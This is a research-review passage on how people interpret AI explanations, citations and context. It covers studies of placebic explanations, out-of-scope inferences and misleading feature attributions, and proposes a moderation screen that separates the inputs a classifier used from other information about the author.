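These documents are more likely than ordinary search results to have influenced the answer, since the model trained on them. But the model may have learned the same thing from thousands of other documents that put it in different words. Liu and colleagues warn that a match "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the answer, or as evidence for it. Showing that a document affected the answer would require retraining the model without it, as with the author's removed posts.

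The lack of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each changed name broke up the matching text, so the tool often failed to rank the true source first for snippets longer than 15 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Matches can also fall in parts of an answer that a reader cares less about. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by an OLMo model. About 86 per cent of the matching text was in the model's reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and 1 per cent in its decision. A decision may be only a word or two, which leaves little text to match, so the low share doesn't show that training had less influence on the decisions.

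Google's double-check feature for its Gemini chatbot searched the web instead of the training data. When a user asked for a check, Google Search looked for pages related to the statements in the answer. According to Google's help page *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, as of March 2026, green meant that the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant. Statements without a colour either had too little information for a check or were not meant as facts. Google cautioned that the link for a green statement was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response".

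The double-check feature may no longer exist. Google still listed it in the help index in May 2026 but had removed it from the page's title by August. In October, Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* no longer mentioned double-checking or the caution that went with it. The page describes a "Sources" button that opens links to "sources and related content", which may include public websites, the user's own files, and emails or documents from connected accounts. The description doesn't tell users how to distinguish content that Gemini used from content that is merely related.

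Details that an assistant remembers about a user raise the same problem. Google's help index also lists a feature that personalises Gemini with memory of past chats. If an assistant displayed "You moderate posts from the river district" beside an answer, the moderator could check whether that memory mattered by asking the question several times before and after deleting it. Asking only once each way wouldn't be enough, because chatbots often choose their words partly at random and the answer might have changed anyway.

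### What citations do to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citation links affect people's trust in a chatbot's answers. In March 2024, 303 participants each asked ten of their own questions on a website that passed the questions to ChatGPT. The site shortened long answers to three sentences and showed answers with no citations, one citation or five. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

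Some participants saw relevant links, and others saw links that the site picked at random from the results for earlier participants' questions. The relevant links came from a Google search for the finished answer. None of the links drove the answer, except perhaps through ChatGPT's training data, so the experiment is direct evidence about how showing such links affects trust.

| Citations shown | Average trust (1 to 10) |
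|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

People shown one or five citations trusted the answers significantly more than people shown none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. After adjusting for differences such as age and education, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

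They conclude that even random citations increase trust. Their estimates imply a gain of only about 0.13 points over no citations, which is small on a ten-point scale. Among answers whose random citations people had checked, average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from trust in answers without citations. They also treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The evidence that relevant links raise trust is therefore much stronger than the evidence that random ones do.

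Participants rarely checked where the links led. They moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 per cent. People who checked tended to report lower trust. Ding and colleagues take this to mean that sceptical people were more likely to check, but seeing an irrelevant address could also have made people sceptical.

Ding and colleagues did not ask participants where they thought the answers had come from, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about whether people mistakenly think answers came from such links. Participants might have trusted an answer more because they believed ChatGPT had read the linked page, or because they realised the link came from a separate search and were reassured that another source seemed to agree.

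## Do people take context for the cause?

To find out whether people mistake context for the cause, researchers have to ask them what they think drove the model's answer and compare their replies with what actually drove it. Most of the evidence is indirect because studies usually measure something else, such as trust.

### What a direct test needs

Suppose two classifiers give the same post a score of 0.90. The post contains a slur, and its author has 12 past offences. The text-only classifier computes s(−2 + 4.2·slur), and the other computes s(−2 + 3·slur + 0.1·offences). Both sums come to 2.2. Every participant sees the post, the score and the author's 12 past offences. A researcher asks, "Did the author's record affect this score?" and offers the answers "yes", "no" and "cannot tell".

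That screen doesn't show what the classifier used, so the right answer is "cannot tell" whichever classifier produced the score. The researcher also shows half the participants a list of the classifier's inputs, to test whether people can recognise context when they have that information.

| Classifier | List of inputs on the screen? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | No | Cannot tell |
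| Text and record | No | Cannot tell |
| Text only | Yes | No |
| Text and record | Yes | Yes |

People who answer "yes" without seeing a list are treating the record as a cause without evidence. The test needs a classifier that uses the record because people may say "yes" about anything on a screen. If 60 per cent said "yes" when the list left the record out, and 65 per cent when the list included it, their answers would barely depend on whether the classifier used the record. The test also needs the "cannot tell" option because people with no opinion would otherwise have to guess, and about half their guesses would look like mistaken beliefs.

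It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment. Bove's question about the two drivers' gender came close, but she reported only total scores, and the gender card revealed the answer.

### Conclusions that go beyond the explanation

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. The study recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79 per cent of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of a model that predicts a person's risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, including blood glucose, insulin and body mass index (BMI).

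For 101 participants, the model was a logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum in the moderation examples, and it used all seven measurements. For the other 99, it was a decision tree, a branching series of questions, and it used only three. Both models are simple enough for the explanations to be faithful, so inaccurate explanations did not cause the participants' mistakes.

Each participant saw four types of explanation:

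- **Feature importance** is a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.
- **A decision surface** is a plot of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary.
- **A counterfactual** is a sentence giving the smallest change to a person's measurements that would reverse the prediction.
- **Model architecture** is the formula or the tree itself.

For every explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them, so the right answer to the other was "cannot infer". For example, a decision surface shows how the model's prediction changes as glucose and BMI vary, but it can't show whether they are the most influential of the seven measurements. Participants who answered "true" or "false" to a statement like this were making an out-of-scope inference.

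| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Correct about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the regression coefficients in the paper. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so except on counterfactuals, people did worse than chance at noticing missing information.

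They were also quite confident in their answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 72 for statements they could judge from the explanation and 67 for those they couldn't. With feature importance and model architecture, people who got the latter statements wrong were significantly more confident than people who got them right. People who scored well on what the explanations did show did not score significantly better on what they left out.

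Participants found feature importance and decision surfaces the easiest to understand but misread them the most. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is partly due to confirmation bias, with people who see that a feature affects a prediction assuming it must be the most important one. They also argue that people can become convinced an explanation is true because it is accessible, and may then be just as convinced of conclusions it doesn't support.

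This pattern is less secure than the paper's title implies. People found model architecture the hardest type to understand, yet they misread it almost as often as the two easy types. The statements people judged also differed between types, so some may have been trickier. The decision-tree group judged the same statement about glucose and BMI after seeing a decision surface and after seeing a counterfactual, so that comparison avoids this problem. The coefficients imply that about 22 per cent were right with the decision surface and 39 per cent with the counterfactual, which supports the claim that people misread the easier explanation more often.

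Some wrong answers may come from common sense rather than a misread chart. A feature importance chart doesn't show whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk, but many people know that a high BMI is a risk factor for diabetes, and a good model would probably treat it as one. Our moderator might similarly reason that networks are concerned about repeat offenders, so the classifier probably takes past offenses into account. Participants may also have been reluctant to admit that they couldn't tell. On average, they chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight, although it was correct four times.

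One question in this study comes close to testing this directly. After seeing the feature importance chart, the decision-tree group judged a statement about whether insulin affected the model's predictions. Insulin was available to the tree, but the tree didn't use it. Participants could work this out from the chart, but going by the coefficients, only about 62 per cent answered correctly. The other 38 per cent gave the opposite answer or chose "cannot infer".

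The logistic regression did use insulin, so asking both groups the same question would have produced most of the design described above. But the group with the logistic regression judged a different statement. Insulin was also a possible input that the other group's model ignored, while an author's record may not be an input to the classifier. The study is therefore strong evidence that people draw conclusions an explanation can't support, but only indirect evidence that they mistake context for the cause.

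### Explanations that contain no information

If people trust an answer more just because it comes with something that looks like a reason, context might raise their trust too. Researchers have tested whether people do this by showing them placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but tell the user nothing useful.

The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent if she said "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a photocopier.

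In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this with an app that recommends meals. They divided 30 people with a background in information technology into three groups of ten. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third saw what the researchers called real explanations, which described how the app calculated calories and nutritional values and how certain it was.

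Participants planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

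Eiband and colleagues conclude only that placebic explanations may produce similar levels of trust to real ones, and they do not test their results for significance. Their caution makes sense with groups this small, because a gap of four salads to none would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time even if explanations made no difference.

The app was a mock-up that only simulated personal recommendations, so the mother's age and weight didn't drive the choice of meals. Yet most people who saw either type of explanation felt they had understood how the algorithm processed those details. This is only indirect evidence that people mistake context for the cause, because the app presented the details as a cause. For example, it asked for them "because the algorithm takes them into account", and participants had every reason to believe this. A line about an author's past offences, by contrast,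 makes no claim about the classifier.

Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several experiments with placebic, or empty, explanations. In one, they strongly increased agreement with a classifier. In another, they raised trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when people thought a machine had. In a third, they made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. If this difference between humans and machines holds generally, placebic explanations may influence people less when they come from a machine.

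Other studies found that poor explanations had no effect or made people trust a system less:

- In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), where people estimated ages with a model's help, explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, trust or understanding. Faulty explanations didn't significantly reduce trust either.
- In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding explanations lowered trust in the most accurate classifier and made no difference to trust in a very bad one.
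- Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but had little to do with how it worked.
- Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy if its explanations made little sense to them.

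Nourani and colleagues' result suggests that people are more sceptical of material shown beside an answer when it makes little sense as a reason. But they may still take context for the cause when it makes good sense as a reason, as an author's past offences do for flagging a post.

### Highlighted words and suspected bias

Beliefs about what a model used can also change what people do. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), 600 people read 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and decided whether each person described was a professor or a teacher.

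The researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies. One could use only words relevant to the task, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers selected biographies on which both models made the same recommendation. One group of participants saw the task-relevant words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting. All three got the same recommendations, eight of them right and six wrong. The wrong ones all followed stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

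People who saw highlighted words then rated how fair the AI's procedures were. Those who saw gendered words gave significantly lower ratings, and people who gave lower ratings overrode more recommendations. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports a 4.5 percentage point gap in overrides between the gendered and task-relevant groups. Over 14 biographies, that is a little more than half an extra override per person.

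The extra overrides were no more accurate. People who saw gendered words moved more women into the professor category, whether or not those women were professors. This reduced the difference between men's and women's error rates but didn't improve the decisions overall. When people saw only task-relevant words, their decisions reinforced the stereotypes and the difference grew.

Accuracy did not change partly because of which biographies were chosen. Of the 12 recommendations that matched a stereotype, half were wrong, so overriding them at random would not change accuracy on average. With a more accurate model, random overrides would mostly replace right answers with wrong ones.

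This is indirect evidence about context, because the highlighted words had driven the recommendations and people were right to think that one model used gendered words. But a moderator who wrongly thought that a classifier had counted an author's record might react in the same way. She might leave a flagged post up because she thought it unfair to flag it for old offences, although the classifier had judged only the words. A small change to the experiment would test this directly by showing the person's gender beside the task-relevant highlights, where it is only context, and measuring whether people override the recommendations more often.

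*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested how people respond to explanations that misrepresent a model. Because features correlate, an explanation can closely match a model's answers while naming different features from the ones the model uses. A designer can therefore leave out race and gender and name more acceptable features instead. The researchers showed such explanations to 41 experts in law and criminal justice.

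Every participant first read that the explanations were correlational, not causal. Even so, two of the explanations led people to trust a model that they found untrustworthy when they saw how it worked. Their stated reasons suggest that trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

This is more direct evidence of the mistake than Schoeffer and colleagues' study, because despite a warning, the experts drew conclusions about a model from features that need not have driven its answers. It is still indirect, since they were shown something presented as an explanation of the model, and the study measured trust instead of asking them which features the model had used. Everyone received the warning, so the study also can't show whether it helped at all.

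### Why people might make the mistake

One proposed reason is that listeners assume what they hear is relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on cooperation, and that people interpret a remark by assuming the speaker had a reason to make it. If the moderator asks a colleague why a post came down and he replies, "She has three removals", he implies that the removals mattered. The moderator may read a screen the same way, particularly if the record appears under the heading "Why this post was flagged".

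The photocopier experiment fits both this account and a simpler one, in which people hear "because" and comply without thinking. Neither that experiment nor Eiband and colleagues' study asked people what they took the reason to mean. A better test would change only the record's heading, from "Why this post was flagged" to "Other information about the author". If people make the mistake because they assume the record is relevant, fewer should make it under the second heading.

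People sometimes infer a cause from coincidence alone. In a 2016 experiment by Thorstad and Wolff, a man in a lift moved his hands apart three times, each time just as the closing doors reopened. A hidden helper was pressing the button outside. Most passengers said that the man had controlled the doors, though they were less convinced after reflection. People might likewise assume at first that a record caused a flag if the two appear at the same moment. This evidence is very indirect, because the passengers were not reading an explanation.

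Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that an explanation succeeds only if the recipient draws the right conclusion from it, and that people interpret an AI's behaviour through the everyday concepts they use to explain one another. A human moderator who mentioned an author's record of past offences would usually be giving her reason for acting, so people may read the record as the classifier's reason too, although the classifier works by adding up numbers.

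Jacovi and colleagues support their framework by identifying what each existing explanation method leaves out, not by measuring what users believe. One testable prediction of the framework is that people will mistake an author's past offences for a cause more often than an equally true but irrelevant fact, such as the month she joined the network. However, in the experiments on placebic explanations, these explanations worked when they came from humans but not when they came from machines, which suggests that people don't treat the two exactly alike.

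People also overrate their own understanding. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. The ratings fell after people tried to explain step by step how the devices worked. Psychologists call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for it in people reading local feature importances for a model of loan defaults. Xuan and colleagues report that these people overestimated the understanding they had gained, and drew conclusions about the model's general behaviour from explanations of single predictions.

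The illusion has the best experimental support of these mechanisms. It can explain why a moderator doesn't notice that she doesn't know what the classifier used, but not why she picks the record, out of everything on the screen, as the cause. A researcher could test its role by asking half the participants to write down how the classifier reached its score, then asking all of them whether the record affected it. If the illusion contributes to the mistake, the people who had to write an explanation should answer "cannot tell" more often.

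### Whether the mistake matters

There are also reasons to doubt that people make this mistake very often, or that it does much harm when they do. A moderator deciding whether to remove a post may use the author's record without ever wondering how the classifier reached its score. If a researcher then asks whether the record affected the score, the moderator has to form an opinion on the spot, and the question itself may prompt her to say yes. The reasons participants gave in Eiband and colleagues' study fit this view. The four people who chose the salad after seeing placebic explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they were thinking about her diet rather than the algorithm's inputs.

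A wrong belief about causes also does not always change the decision. The moderator who wrongly thought that a text-only flag included the author's record ended up 67 per cent sure instead of 86. This mattered because the network required her to be 80 per cent sure, but if it had required only 60, she would have removed the post either way. Even a causal explanation can make a decision worse, as it did when Bilgic and Mooney's participants overrated books.

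The two objections require different measurements. To find out whether people hold a belief about causes, researchers can ask them what the score would be if the author had no past offences. For the two classifiers that both gave 0.90, the right answers are 0.90 for the text-only one and 0.73 for the one that uses the record. Someone who says the record "affected" the score but still predicts 0.90 probably meant something looser by the word. Researchers should also offer "I haven't thought about it" as an answer, and ask only after participants have made all their decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues also waited until then to ask about fairness, so that the questions wouldn't influence how people used the recommendations.

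A researcher can test whether the belief matters by correcting it for some people and comparing their decisions with everyone else's. For example, all participants could see flags from the text-only classifier beside the authors' records, and half could also be told that the classifier never received the records. If the correction changes what people believe but not what they remove, the mistake is harmless for that task. If the corrected group makes more accurate decisions, the difference in accuracy measures the harm.

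The posts have to include enough wrong flags for bad decisions to show up. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) has a suitable design. Each participant sees eight problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and the AI's answer is wrong for four of them, so someone who accepts every answer is right only half the time. An equal split would overstate how often flags are wrong on a real network, but it would help distinguish moderators who weigh the record correctly from those who simply trust the flag.

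## Which ways of showing context reduce the mistake?

The simplest way to stop a moderator from mistaking context for the cause of a classifier's decision is to tell her that the classifier didn't use it. Experiments on a related mistake suggest that stating such a limit helps, and helps more when the screen also shows information that answers her question. Most of this evidence is indirect because it concerns explanations of features that the model did use.

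### Why more explanations did not correct people

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how people draw conclusions that an explanation can't support, and what might correct them. They first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. A neural network had used six facts about an applicant called Alex, such as how often he paid on time, to give him a score of 31 out of 100. He needed 50 for a higher credit limit.

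The participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time: a bar chart of local feature importance, a counterfactual, and a set of curves. Each curve showed how Alex's score would change if one fact about him varied and the others stayed the same, a technique called individual conditional expectation.

For each explanation, the participants said which facts had affected the score most, whether a given fact had raised or lowered it, what would happen if that fact increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation gave enough information to answer all four questions.

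People usually read the explanations correctly, but when an explanation didn't contain the answer, they often invented a way to get one. All nine used the curves to rank the facts by importance, and one reasoned that the fact with the steepest curve must have mattered most. But a curve's slope shows how the score would change if the fact's value changed. The fact's contribution to the current score also depends on how far its value is from the average. In a linear model, if Alex's payment rate were exactly average, it would contribute nothing, however steep its curve.

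Xuan and colleagues then put all three explanations on one dashboard, which together could answer every question. This did not reliably correct the misreadings and sometimes reinforced them. One participant ranked the facts from the curves, confirmed the ranking with the bar chart, and took this as a sign that curves show importance. Another found the bar chart confusing and relied on the curves for everything. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told people what was wrong with their original reasoning.

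Xuan and colleagues call these explanations leaky. The term comes from software, where a "leaky abstraction" is a simplification that users can't apply correctly without knowing some of the details it hides. An explanation hides how a program produced it, and whether that makes it leaky depends on the question people use it to answer. Hiding these details does no harm if the explanation is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, people need the hidden details to realise this, and they tend to fill the gap with assumptions.

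A moderator can't tell why the classifier flagged the post from the author's record alone, because she would also need to know what information the classifier received.

### Stating the limit and answering the question

Explanation Navigator is a chatbot designed to correct the assumption as well as answer the question. When someone looking at an explanation asks about it, the system goes through four steps:

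1. It identifies what the person wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that, using notes on the explanation's purpose, how a program generates it and what nobody can conclude from it.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the person so and gives the reason.
4. It then shows a second explanation that can answer the question, and explains why it is suitable.

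If someone looking at the curves asks which fact mattered most, the chatbot replies that the curves can't rank the facts because each curve varies one fact at a time, and then shows the bar chart. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, but separate programs calculate the charts. In a test of 100 questions, the language model chose the right program for 83.

An online experiment with 316 people tested the system. About half saw feature importance charts and the rest saw curves. Within each half, one group received only the explanation, with a short note on what it showed. Another used a chatbot that stopped after the third step, so it stated the limit but offered no second explanation. The last group used the full system.

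Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without using the chatbot. The right answer to six of the ten was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer.

| What participants had | Feature importance | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
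| Chatbot that stated the limit | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that stated the limit and showed a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

All the differences between these groups were statistically significant. People had not simply become readier to answer "cannot tell", since they also did better on the questions that the feature importance chart could answer. Accuracy on those was 67.6 per cent with the explanation only, 79.2 per cent with the limit stated and 80.4 per cent with the full system. (The paper's overall accuracies for feature importance don't quite match these figures, but the full system's gain is about 27 percentage points either way.)

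Some of the gain over the explanation alone may have come from extra time and attention. Chatbot users were instructed to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and they took about 16 minutes to finish the study, compared with 10 for people without a chatbot. This can't easily explain the gap between the two chatbots, because their users took almost equally long.

No group received the second explanation without the stated limit. Xuan and colleagues left this design out because it had not reliably corrected people in the interviews, but nine interviews are too few to estimate the size of its effect. So the experiment shows that adding a suitable explanation to a stated limit helps, but not that the stated limit is necessary.

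People rated the feature importance chart as less detailed when the chatbot only told them what the chart couldn't show than when it also gave them a second explanation. For the curves, the ratings did not differ significantly.

All this evidence about context is indirect, because the model used every feature that participants saw. Participants had to recognise when a chart couldn't answer a question, rather than identify facts that the model had never received.

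### How to choose the second explanation

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, had already proposed a way to pair explanations so that each corrects the other's likely misreadings. They call these complementary explanations. A designer starts by listing what the first explanation shows, what it leaves out and which of the missing facts people are likely to infer wrongly. She then looks for a second explanation that

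- adds new information,
- gives a broader or more detailed view,
- repeats little of the first, and
- shares enough with the first for people to connect the two.

Finally, she estimates how much the second explanation, Y, adds to the first, X:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share. If Y conveys 5 units and shares 2 with X, the gain is 3. The formula is more of a guide than a measurement, because Xuan and colleagues suggest estimating H from properties like length and number of features but set no standard unit. Designers shouldn't simply maximise the gain, because people may be unable to connect two explanations that share nothing.

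The main example is a model that predicts heart attacks. A feature importance chart shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's risk, so he may conclude that lowering his cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual shows that he could change the prediction by lowering his blood pressure and exercising more. But if he saw only the counterfactual, he might conclude that blood pressure and exercise had contributed most. From both together, he can learn which factors contributed most and which changes would alter the prediction. By contrast, a counterfactual and a set of decision rules would largely repeat each other.

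The 2025 paper contains no user tests. It argues that listing everything an explanation leaves out would overwhelm people, and proposes comparing paired explanations against stated limits. The later experiment made only part of that comparison because everyone who received a second explanation was also told the limit.

A moderator who sees the record of a flagged post's author is likely to infer that the record caused the flag. It would help to also show the word that did cause it and the score the post would have had without that word, since both add new information about the same post. A chart of the most influential words across all posts would be worse because it wouldn't show why this post was flagged.

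### A label that says the model did not use an item

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested a label on genuine context. After practising on 12 houses, 664 people estimated the sale prices of 12 others with a model's help. They saw eight facts about each house. The model received all but three of these: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's material and finish.

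One group saw no label. Another saw a notice at the start of practice that listed the three missing facts. The third saw the notice alongside every house, with the three facts highlighted. This notice read, "The model does not have access to the information highlighted in yellow", and suggested that people take this into account.

Holstein and colleagues used a formula based on the model's price and the three missing facts to predict people's estimates. With the repeated notice, the formula's error fell by almost half. The drop came entirely from people who had spent a lot of time browsing homes. Without repeated reminders, they seem to have relied less on the model and more on their own reading of the facts.

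But their estimates did not become significantly more accurate. The notice shown only once made estimates slightly worse among people with less experience. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it may have lowered people's trust in the model without showing them how to use it. A label should therefore stay beside the item it describes rather than appear only in training.

The task may partly explain the lack of improvement. People in every group learned to use the bathrooms and the material rating, because there were only eight facts and they saw the real prices during practice. A moderator with a crowded screen, who rarely finds out whether she was right, might benefit more from a label.

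This is direct evidence about how such a label affects decisions, but only indirect evidence about the mistake, because nobody asked participants whether they thought the three facts had affected the model's price.

A true label can also encourage people to count the same information twice. Heating type predicts a house's price well by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 per cent because other inputs already carried most of the same information. Someone who read that the model lacked the heating type might therefore adjust the price for information it already largely reflected. Holstein and colleagues did not see this happen, perhaps because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating.

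An author's record may likewise overlap with the words the classifier already scored. A network that has measured the overlap could add to the label how much the record matters. In the earlier example with 1,000 posts, the label might read, "Not used by the classifier. Among flagged posts, 86% of those by authors with a record were hateful, compared with 61% of those by other authors."

### Showing what did drive the answer

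In *Explanation Navigator*, people did better when they saw an explanation that answered their question. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides evidence on showing people the facts that drove a model's answer beside facts it didn't use. In four experiments, 3,800 people used a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment. For some participants, the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, so the other six facts were context.

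Some participants also saw the model's rule, which was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. They guessed the model's prices more accurately than any other group, including people who knew that the model used two facts but couldn't see the weights. This is close to direct evidence that showing the rule reduces the mistake, because predicting the price correctly meant leaving out the other six facts. But the researchers did not check whether other people's errors came from counting those facts.

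Seeing the rule also made people worse at spotting the model's mistakes. One apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the rule gave

3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

which was far too high for a one-bedroom apartment. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout. In their last experiment, a red warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the difference. The moderator's screen should therefore show the one or two words that mattered most, not every weight.

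### A separate panel and a control

A separate panel would put the author's record under its own heading, away from the score. Holstein and colleagues kept used and unused facts in one table, so their experiment didn't test whether separating them would help. The design guideline *Provide Contextual Information* recommends placing explanations together with context for expert users such as doctors, but it doesn't distinguish facts the model used from facts it didn't. Two side-by-side panels with different headings would follow this advice and keep used and unused facts separate, though the moderator would have one more place to look.

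An interactive control would let her change the three past removals to none and see that the score stays at 0.91. The full *Explanation Navigator* system can recalculate a score after a change, but the experiment did not test this feature separately. In Bove's insurance study, people who could try another car were more satisfied but answered slightly fewer questions correctly, so being able to experiment doesn't guarantee understanding.

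The control should also let the moderator change something that does affect the score. If she can delete "vermin" and watch the score fall to 0.15, she knows that the control works and that the record made no difference. She might still conclude that the record is irrelevant to her own decision, so the screen should state that it is relevant. Trying changes takes longer than reading a label, which is a good reason to make the control optional.

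### Judging the post first

Designers can also delay information until people have formed their own view. This delay is a cognitive forcing function, a technique that interrupts quick judgements to make people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such functions originated in fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose.

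*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or decide first and then revise their decision. The table shows what happened when the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

| | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
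|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Suggestion delayed | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Delaying the suggestion helped, but people without the AI still did much better on these meals. Participants also rated the delayed designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly, so the result can't be credited to deciding first in particular.

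Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something similar when people priced all 12 apartments before they saw the model. Those who then saw its weights were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes. But in a pilot where people priced each apartment just before seeing the model's price for it, those who had already seen the two-fact rule on other apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's. A moderator who has reviewed hundreds of flags may learn the classifier's patterns in the same way, so her first judgement would not be fully independent.

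These experiments delayed the AI's answer, not context, so they are indirect evidence. Delaying the author's record could stop it from influencing how the moderator reads "See you all Thursday". Delaying the conversation would probably do harm. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, found that people judged most Reddit comments differently depending on whether they saw the preceding comment. The moderator should therefore see the conversation before the author's record.

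### A redesigned screen

Suppose the river-district post was a reply to a friend's message, "We sold out before you even got to the market!" The new screen first shows the message and the reply. It shows the classifier's result and the author's record side by side only after the moderator has answered a question about the post.

| Part of the screen | Exact wording |
|---|---|
| First question | "Does this post break the hate speech rule?" [Yes] [No] [Can't tell] |
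| Left panel, heading | "What the classifier used" |
| Left panel, text | "The classifier scored only the words of this post. Score: 0.91. Without 'vermin': 0.15. The network flags posts at 0.80 or more." |
| Right panel, heading | "Other information about the author" |
| Right panel, text | "The classifier did not use this information to score the post. The panel on the left shows what it used. Posts removed in the past year: 3 of 400." |
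| Optional control | "Try a change" [Set past removals to 0] [Delete "vermin"] |
| Result for past removals | "Score: 0.91 (no change). This information may still matter to your decision." |
| Result for "vermin" | "Score: 0.15 (was 0.91)." |
| Last question | "Do you want to change your answer?" [Yes] [No] |

The text in the right panel states the limit and points to the answer, as the full *Explanation Navigator* system does. It includes the words "to score the post" because the author's old posts may have helped to train the classifier. The panel omits the list of six suspended accounts because whom an author follows is weak evidence about what a post means.

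The moderator might answer "No" to the first question because the post looks like teasing. The left panel then shows her that one word caused the flag. The right panel gives her a reason to reconsider, and she knows the score doesn't already include it. If the network keeps both of her answers, it can also measure how often the panels change a decision.

The first question would probably add the most time. If it took five seconds for each of 600 posts a day, it would add 50 minutes a day. A network could reserve the question for posts that might lead to a suspension. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), a study of 25 Snapchat moderators, found that structured explanations made them faster, so explanations themselves don't have to slow people down. The redesign combines ideas from separate experiments, so a network would need to test the whole screen on its own moderators.

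The labels also have to change when the classifier does. If engineers add past removals to its inputs, the right panel should read, "The score already includes this author's past removals. Do not count them again." The software should generate each label from the classifier's current list of inputs, because a designer who wrote the original label by hand might not hear about the change.

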